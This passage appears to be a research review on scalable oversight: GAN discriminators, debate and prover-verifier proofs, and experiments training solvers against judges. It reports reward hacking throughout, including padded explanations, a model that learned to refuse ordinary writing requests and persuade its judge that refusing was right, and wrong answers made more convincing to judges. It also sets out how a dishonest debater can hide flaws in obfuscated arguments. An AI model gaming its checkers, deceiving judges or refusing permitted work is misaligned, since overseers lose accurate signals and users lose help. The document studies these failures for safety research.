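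Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator has to remain optimal relative to the generator, but that favouring it is not enough to keep training stable. One possible reason is that the discriminator was memorising its training images. It distinguished those images from generated ones with more than 98 per cent accuracy, but scored only 50 to 55 per cent on real images it had not trained on, about the same as guessing. Brock and colleagues did not consider this a defect in itself, since the discriminator's job is to guide the generator, not to generalise. They suspected, however, that a discriminator that has memorised the real images gets little gradient from them, drifts towards rejecting everything and then changes abruptly to correct this. Consistent with this, the same kind of model stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations on a data set of 292 million images. However,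 a smaller discriminator, which should memorise less, made the results worse.

Brock and colleagues could stop the collapses with a penalty known as R1, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing steeply around real images. At the usual strength, it stabilised training but cut the Inception Score by 45 per cent. At a tenth of that strength, it still cut the score by 20 per cent. They preferred to let the runs collapse and keep the model saved beforehand. For several years this looked like a basic trade-off between stability and quality.

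### A loss that removes much of the trade-off

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, present evidence that much of the trouble came from the loss. Their model, R3GAN, scores a generated image relative to a real one, through the difference *D*(*G*(*z*)) − *D*(*x*), so the generator can no longer succeed just by moving its images across a single boundary. This relativistic loss, introduced by an earlier researcher, does not always converge by itself, so R3GAN adds both R1 and a matching penalty, R2, on steep changes in *D* around generated images.

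The penalties are meant to keep the discriminator flat once the generated distribution matches the real one, so that nothing pushes the generator away again. The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues doesn't do this, because it aims for a slope of 1 even when the distributions match. Huang and colleagues prove that their loss converges if training starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps.

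That proof needs only one of the two penalties, but experiments needed both. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a set of images with 1,000 equally common kinds:

| Loss | Kinds of image produced | Divergence from the true mix |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Original, R1 only | training diverged | – |

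The failures show the limits of proofs that hold only near equilibrium, because the networks are far from equilibrium early in training. At that stage, a powerful discriminator can be smooth around real images while changing sharply around generated ones. In both failed runs, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded, and with the relativistic loss, no R1 strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. Unstable training and missing kinds are separate problems, since the run with the original loss and both penalties was stable but its generator still missed almost a third of the kinds.

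On larger tasks, Huang and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images as represented by an image classifier. Lower values are better. R3GAN reached 2.75 on photographs of faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an earlier model with many stabilising tricks. The new loss contributed little to this directly. In a shorter series of tests, it improved the FID of a stripped-down model only from 12.46 to 11.65, and more modern network designs then brought it to 7.05. The loss mainly helped by making training stable enough for those designs to work.

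R3GAN is weaker evidence about imbalance than about loss functions, because its generator and discriminator had about 25 million weights each in the face tests. StyleGAN-XL, which Huang and colleagues use for comparison, is a better example of unequal sizes. On a data set of small photographs, its generator had 18 million weights and its discriminator had 125 million, and its FID of 1.85 was slightly better than R3GAN's 1.96. Evidently, a discriminator can be seven times the generator's size without ruining training. R3GAN's results do not extend to high-resolution ImageNet or text-to-image generation.

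### Discriminators for video and language

Most image and video generators are now diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many steps. Developers use discriminators to train faster versions that need only one step or a few, and this training can still fail when the discriminator gets too far ahead. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025), the discriminator's loss fell to zero without an approximate form of the R1 penalty, and the generator produced plain coloured plates. With the penalty, the loss stayed above zero and training was stable. A deeper discriminator then gave better images, as expected if a strong discriminator is harmful only when its output becomes too steep or too flat. The method combines the penalty with the −log *D* loss. *SeedVR2* (2025), a model that restores poor-quality video in one step, builds on this method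 and changes the loss further to keep training stable.

Language models are harder to train this way because choosing a word is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the discriminator's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, from the teacher's written answers alone. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.

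Chi and colleagues conclude that balance between the student and the discriminator is crucial. When a student with 3 billion parameters was trained against a discriminator of 7 billion instead of one its own size, its rating by GPT-4o fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For a student of 7 billion, moving to a discriminator of 14 billion lowered the rating from 50.8 to 50.5. The differences are small, and Chi and colleagues did not report a test with a smaller discriminator, so the comparison mainly shows that extra size did not help. The preparation stage before adversarial training had a clearer effect. In that stage, the student learns directly from the teacher's answers while the discriminator is trained to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The 7-billion student scored 49.7 without its own preparation and 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below the 49.2 of a student that had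 only copied the teacher.

*Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025), which trains a fast diffusion model for text, uses similar precautions. Its discriminator first trains against a frozen student, and limits on the rewards and gradients prevent very large updates. Both methods give the discriminator a head start, but Chi and colleagues give the student one too.

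A later study suggests that the student can learn from a discriminator that usually identifies the teacher's answer. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) repeated the method of Chi and colleagues and tracked the discriminator through 748 updates. It picked out the teacher's answer 89 per cent of the time on average. The student could still improve because its training, like that of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, compares each answer with others in its group. Eight answers may receive different scores even when all of them are recognisably the student's.

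The discriminator sometimes became too weak, and its accuracy fell below chance six times in that run. Ma and colleagues attribute this to training it only on the student's latest answers. If a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the newest examples contain few invented facts, and the discriminator may forget how to recognise them before the student starts inventing facts again. When they kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and drew half of each training batch from it, the number of dips fell from six to one, and the students' average ratings rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across two student models and three judges. The ratings are stronger evidence than the dips because they come from three runs per student rather than a single run.

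### Lost signal and exploitable checkers

These remedies help the generator follow the discriminator's score whether or not the score is right, which is an important limit for safety. When *D* is 0.001, the −log *D* loss pushes the generator towards a higher score almost a thousand times more strongly than the original log(1 − *D*) loss does. If the nearest way to raise the score is to exploit an error in the discriminator, the loss pushes the generator to do that.

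Arjovsky and Bottou found a case of this in their own remedy. It arises when the discriminator trains on noisy images but the generator gets its gradient from the discriminator's response to clean ones. Clean generated images form such a thin set that errors on them don't affect the discriminator's loss, yet the generator optimises on that set. The noise restores the generator's gradient, but following it leads to meaningless samples with good scores. Their solution was to add noise to the generated images when training either network, so that the discriminator scores the same kind of input it trains on.

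Chi and colleagues compared an updated discriminator with a frozen one. For the frozen version, they trained a discriminator against a fixed student, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing overlong answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) that no longer resembled the teacher's. The frozen discriminator gave plenty of signal throughout. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps, though milder drift is hard to rule out. On the main test, the 7-billion-parameter student trained with the updated discriminator averaged 414 tokens per answer, compared with 329 for the teacher.

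Updating the discriminator works well here because the developers always know which images came from the data set and which answers came from the teacher, so they can correct it at every step without asking anyone to label the examples. Such labels aren't automatically available for a judge that decides whether a proof is valid or an action is safe.

Even a correct discriminator measures only resemblance. *TAD* (2026) trains robot controllers to imitate a teacher, using log *D* − log(1 − *D*) as the reward. This equals the logit, so it does not flatten out when the discriminator is confident, but it still measures how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the teacher's, not whether the robot completed the task.

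Evaluation metrics can also miss the same flaws as the discriminator. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator contains a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and FID relies on such a classifier too. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which this overlap improved FID without making the images look better to people. StyleGAN-XL's narrow lead over R3GAN may therefore be partly due to the overlap. Images are easy to test independently because anyone can look at them, but it is much harder to test arguments that the people checking them cannot fully follow.

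## What the proofs about debate and prover-verifier games assume about strength

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases where a judge has to decide between arguments too long or too difficult to follow in full. Part of the support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover that it does not trust. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe two properties they want a verifier to have. A verifier is complete if, whenever the correct answer is "yes", some prover can convince it of that. It is sound if no prover can trick it into answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Soundness is demanding because it must hold even against provers far stronger than the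 verifier.

### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

In the idealised game, the judge has limited computing time and the two debaters have unlimited computing power. Write *H* for the judge's procedure and *q* for the question. A judge working alone can answer only what *H*(*q*) can compute. If a debater may add a statement *x*, the judge can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check. If an opponent may reply, the debater needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates extend the pattern:

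there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) accepts

Irving and colleagues show that optimal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length *n* of the question, for example as *n*² or *n*³ but not as 2ⁿ. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

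One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, a dishonest debater claims there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are 11. In each round it must split its count between the two halves of the range, and its opponent narrows the debate to the half with the false count.

| Range in dispute | Claimed count | Claimed split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 5 |
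| 17–32 | 6 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 2 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 2 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

The dishonest debater now has to claim that 27 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 9. The judge has only added small numbers and checked one of them.

For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, about 200 rounds are enough. The opponent's job is much harder, because it has to know in every round which half contains the false count. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n* digits, or about 10³⁰ steps for 200. The proof assumes that the honest debater can do this. Irving and colleagues also warn that the debaters should be roughly matched, since a much stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest giving both the same weights.

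"AI Safety via Debate" reports a toy experiment in which both debaters played close to optimally. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it recognised 59.4 per cent of digits when the pixels were random. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both chose their pixels by searching thousands of continuations and using the judge itself to evaluate them. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if it did not. These results are encouraging for debates between equally strong debaters, but the experiment did not test unequal ones.

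Later work shows that the judge can do even less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In a calculation of about a million elementary operations (2²⁰), for example, one debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation it is and 3 more to check its output against its two inputs. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge only has to read a similarly small number of bits, which grows with the logarithm of the question's length. However, the result still assumes all-powerful debaters, so it reduces the worry about a weak judge but not about a weak honest debater.

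### When neither debater can find the flaw

Real debaters have limits. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but can't tell which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, and almost every small range the judge might check contains no factor. They do not expect this trick to work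 in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust it, but they could find no similar warning sign in the arguments about physics.

They also describe a general recipe for a dishonest debater. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It uses the subclaim to support the answer, then repeats the process. After ten such steps, a wrong answer rests on about five false claims on average, and the debater may not know which ones are false.

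The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. In both cases, one debater says an error is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step. Thirty independent steps at that level would give only 74 per cent confidence in the conclusion.

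This greatly reduces what debate can establish. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These conclusions have a written proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check, possibly using random choices.

Equal strength between debaters is not enough to make debate safe. Even if they are copies of one model, the dishonest one may still win, because building a long, flawed argument takes less work than finding the flaw.

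### Withstanding a liar of unlimited strength

Equal strength is not always necessary either. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater with polynomial computing time beats a liar with unlimited time. The judge may consult human opinion, which the paper treats as a black box that gives answers without reasons.

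In the simplest version, one debater writes out its entire argument step by step, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements stays constant. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because the honest one can recheck every step. As far as the two debaters are concerned, this comes close to what Garrabrant means by robustness to relative scale.

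Human judgements vary, which complicates the proof. Suppose a debater is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study as flawed. It has to predict what share of people would agree with excluding it, say three-quarters. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the debater loses if its prediction is too far from the share who agree.

Errors too small for this check to catch could still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that if the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K*δ. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but does not depend on the argument's length. The published protocol uses 192*d*² log 100 judgements, where *d* is 150*K*, which is nearly 20 million even when *K* is 1. A practical version would presumably use far fewer and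 accept a weaker guarantee.

The method removes the need to keep up with the dishonest debater. Its larger drawback is that a person must be able, at least in principle, to check the whole argument, and the AI must be able to write it out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. The honest debater also has to predict human judgement accurately at every step.

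### Estimating where an argument might fail

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also covers debates that explore only part of an argument, but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

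A dishonest prover gains little from a flaw that it can't find itself. Suppose it offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01.

An honest prover can also lose under these rules, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with ten essential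 steps has ρ = 10, because an error in any step invalidates the proof.

The value of ρ also affects how much the debaters can learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where *d* is the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The honest prover may therefore get almost no learning signal from a correct argument if it is fragile.

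Stability matters only for completeness. Without it, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but true ones may fail too. Barnes, who had identified the original problem, praised the formal work but did not think the protocol solved her examples. A judge could always have been sound by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, so the hard part was accepting honest arguments.

Under the theorem, an honest prover wins against an estimator of any size if its argument is stable and it has correct answers to all its subclaims. An honest estimator, by contrast, needs somewhat more computing power than the prover and must be able to draw on everything the prover can do. How much more power it needs depends heavily on the number of subclaims, *q*, because the bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

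Irving confirmed this limit in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a forum post that explains the method. A reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the two are supposed to have the same knowledge and methods. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

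The main theorem in the first version contained an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects. The corrected definition limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the original used probabilities that depended on other subclaims.

If an argument has enough redundancy, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they construct proofs that use a single prover. In one setting, the conclusion must stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong. If that share is 5 per cent, a prover has to falsify more than 5 per cent of the judgements to change the conclusion, and a verifier that checks 60 at random will miss every false one less than 5 per cent of the time. The full method is more complicated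 because some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, so the prover has to commit to its answers at the start by sending short summaries that the verifier can test later.

Some of these proofs hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but they can't cover every problem. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers' proof that no single-prover method works for all computations that consult a black box. If one wrong judgement can reverse the conclusion, the verifier has to check every judgement.

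### Why the verifier should commit first

The judge has followed fixed rules so far, but in a prover-verifier game the verifier also learns, and the outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues study a game that rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. They ask whether a complete and sound checking rule is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium gives such a rule.

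| Who commits first | Is a good rule an equilibrium? | Does every equilibrium give a good rule? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes | Nothing, in theory |
| Neither | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover | No | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |

When the prover goes first and the verifier adapts to its messages, the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. The prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose "yes" is the correct answer half the time, and informative messages lead the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when it is correct and 0.1 when it is not. The prover's average loss is then 1.20. If the messages carry no information, the verifier's best choice is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss falls to 0.69.

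When the verifier goes first, it can commit to a rule that accepts only good evidence. The prover then gains by supplying such evidence where it exists and can't gain from false evidence. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the question, because otherwise it could pick one that always gives the correct answer to that question. The result assumes that the verifier can carry out at least one complete and sound rule. The prover can be much stronger than the verifier, as long as the verifier is strong enough to apply such a rule.

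Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images, each containing a red or blue plus sign. The verifier had to identify the colour but could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. Calculating the verifier-first equilibrium was too difficult, so they trained the two networks in alternation. Then they froze the verifier and strengthened the prover, either by training it further or by optimising its messages directly. On a scale where 1 means the verifier never accepted a false claim, it scored 1.0 and 0.99. A verifier trained only with a helpful prover scored 0.

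That result contrasts with BigGAN, whose generator collapsed as soon as Brock and colleagues froze the discriminator. A likely reason is that the verifier could check the prover's evidence in the image itself, whereas the discriminator had only learned to recognise the kinds of fake it had recently seen. But finding a plus sign is very easy, and good checks are harder to find for the language tasks to which Kirchner and colleagues later applied the game.

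Prover-estimator debate needs the opposite order, with the prover committing before the estimator. The two results are compatible because the estimator is the prover's opponent, not the checker, and must respond to what the prover does in order to keep up with it. The human judge and the scoring rules act as the checker, and they are in place before the prover or the estimator trains.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

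In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and further runs used 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. The commercial models GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge.

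The main run lasted up to 100 iterations. Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every iteration to match the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only every fifth iteration, at most 20 times, to approximate the order that the theory requires.

Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. The larger models didn't fix this, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near one half.

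Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support their claim that the failure is structural and not merely a result of the models' size. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They also write in the abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. In addition, their estimator learned directly from the judge's labels instead of from the reward in the original game.

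The failure therefore seems to come from the training, and the experiment never got far enough to test the protocol. It shows that correct incentives do little to help a prover that can't yet write coherent subclaims, because any reward it earns is mostly noise and gives reinforcement learning no useful signal.

### What an equilibrium proof leaves open

An equilibrium proof may allow a large capability gap between two learners, as the proof for doubly-efficient debate does. But it doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium, or how the learners will behave on the way.

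Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would construct it. Nobody can run the procedure, because each step needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing time to find. The proof shows that the estimator need not be much larger than the prover if there are few subclaims. It doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

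Being close to equilibrium may not be enough either. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near equilibrium would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they say this hope is far from a solid argument. They also describe a cycle that could keep debaters from settling near equilibrium. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One then starts lying again and wins. Ma and colleagues' discriminator similarly forgot how to recognise old faults in the student's answers. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but is not guaranteed to.

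Developers who want to rely on these proofs therefore need evidence about the training run. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask for an "exploration guarantee", or evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. Without it, a debater might look honest only because it hasn't yet found a profitable lie or is deliberately holding back.

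Prover-estimator debate offers a partial test of whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, at equilibrium, the prover's average reward falls below a known threshold if the prover can't support its claims with stable arguments. But if the prover has outgrown the estimator, it can earn a high reward by exploiting the estimator's mistakes, and the run will look like a success.

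## Experiments that train a solver against a judge or verifier

Proofs about equilibria do not establish how training affects a checker that makes mistakes. Researchers can test this by keeping a second measure of quality out of the training and tracking whether the checker's scores diverge from it. The second measure is usually a set of reference answers or a larger model whose preferences are defined as the truth.

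### How far a frozen reward model can guide training

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurement in 2022, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "truth". This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and its imitations had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Besides reinforcement learning, the team used a simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the imitation selects the one it scores highest.

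One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small imitation of the large model chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the large model scored at 0.48. When it chose from 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the large model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and its pick from 30,000 answers was good again, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

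Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's outputs and the original model's, so that *d* grows as optimisation continues. The true score *R* was close to

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α describes the early gain and β how quickly the imitation's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*n* and at log *d* = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, larger imitations had a smaller β and almost the same α, which moves the peak a long way. If α/β rose from 2 to 3 because β fell, the peak would move from *d* = 2.7 to *d* = 7.4, and the best true score would rise by about 80 per cent.

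Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. No imitation was large enough to remove the peak in the true score, and a penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect on that score as stopping early. Their finding that the optimised model's size made little difference is less certain, because they tried only two sizes. They also warn that these models were too weak to manipulate a checker deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

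A checker also improves with more training data, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a ceiling on the true gain from *M* comparisons when the optimised model may move a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread of true scores, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the maximum gain. If *p* is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises that maximum by only 37 per cent. The derivation assumes that true scores are independent and normally distributed, which is surely false for real answers. Even so, curves of this form very closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores. A developer can easily keep adding optimisation, but the number of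 labels must grow exponentially to keep it worthwhile.

### The kind of error matters

Two imperfect checkers can fail in opposite ways. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control policies, programs that allow or block an action according to ten features such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision and give every explanation a true score.

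Training against the exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One flawed checker tested only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra features. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three mattered. The checker's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another checker tested only whether the model correctly named the decision, allow or block. The model almost always did, so all attempts in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal.

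The solver and the task were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the checker. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this difference before training by measuring how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The first did so 21 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. A language model acting as judge did no harm in their runs. In repeat experiments, the padding checker always lowered the true score relative to exact training, by varying amounts that they could not explain.

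### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural way to strengthen a judge is to let it reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the true scores and trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce them, some immediately and others after reasoning. They then froze each judge and used it to supply the reward for training three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

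Every model trained against a judge that scored immediately ended up severely hacking its reward. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b ratings peaked higher and collapsed later, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but they collapsed even with the largest judge.

Models trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do far better. Their ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to get high ratings by refusing ordinary writing requests and adding text that persuaded the judge that refusal was the right response. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against the trick did not stop it from working.

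The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which another model, here GPT-4.1, compares answers with a baseline's. The Llama model scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. The other two models scored much lower, so training against a reasoning judge does not always produce this result.

This failure is more worrying than a collapse because the usual warning sign, a gap between the two scores, never appeared. The score used as ground truth was inflated too. A small model also fooled much larger judges, the reverse of what their sizes would suggest. A likely reason is that the small reasoning judges learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may have copied its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues left out the copying stage, the ordinary collapse returned.

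Tests of the judges before training did little to predict these results. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first reached 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Such tests use answers that have not been optimised against the judge.

### Self-play that makes wrong answers more convincing

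In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers. Training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer it had accepted. Zhou kept a set of reference answers hidden during this process, as a check that persuasive answers could not influence. To leave plenty of room for error, Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem first.

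After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while accuracy had gone from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. The original, unchanged judge accepted 89 per cent of the new wrong answers, compared with 65 per cent of the old ones. The rise was therefore not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient, even though the same model served as both solver and judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the inflation disappeared.

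The possible damage has a simple limit. Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers, so it overstates accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *am* ≤ 1 − *a*

A judge can overrate only wrong answers, so the gap between its score and the solver's true accuracy cannot exceed the solver's error rate. At the starting accuracy of 20.9 per cent, the limit was 79.1 percentage points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 83.6 per cent, the limit was 16.4 points and the gap was 8.6. The gap can therefore be large on problems at the edge of a solver's ability, where it makes many mistakes and developers most need a judge.

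Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 56.9% | 76.6% |

Even when the original Qwen judge, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, 55 per cent of the wrong answers still passed. When their unanimous verdict was the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not among the three, also accepted wrong answers more often.

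Changing the judge's procedure did help. The judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In another version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the solver's answer and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. When used as a training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

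The judge could solve 93 per cent of these problems by itself, while the weakened solver could solve about 20 per cent. The solver still learned to exploit the judge's errors, because reading a plausible answer kept the judge from using what it knew. The remedy, having the judge commit to its own answer before it reads the solver's, depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. On programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse when it had to commit first, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The method therefore helps little when the solver has outgrown the judge.

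Exploitation did not always occur, even with an ordinary judge. When Zhou repeated the self-play with a Gemma model, acceptance rose in three of five runs and stayed flat in the other two.

### Retraining the verifier

An alternative is to update the checker during training. Gao and colleagues estimated that covering the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true score by β*d* log *k*. Going from one stage to ten would add 2.3β*d*. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

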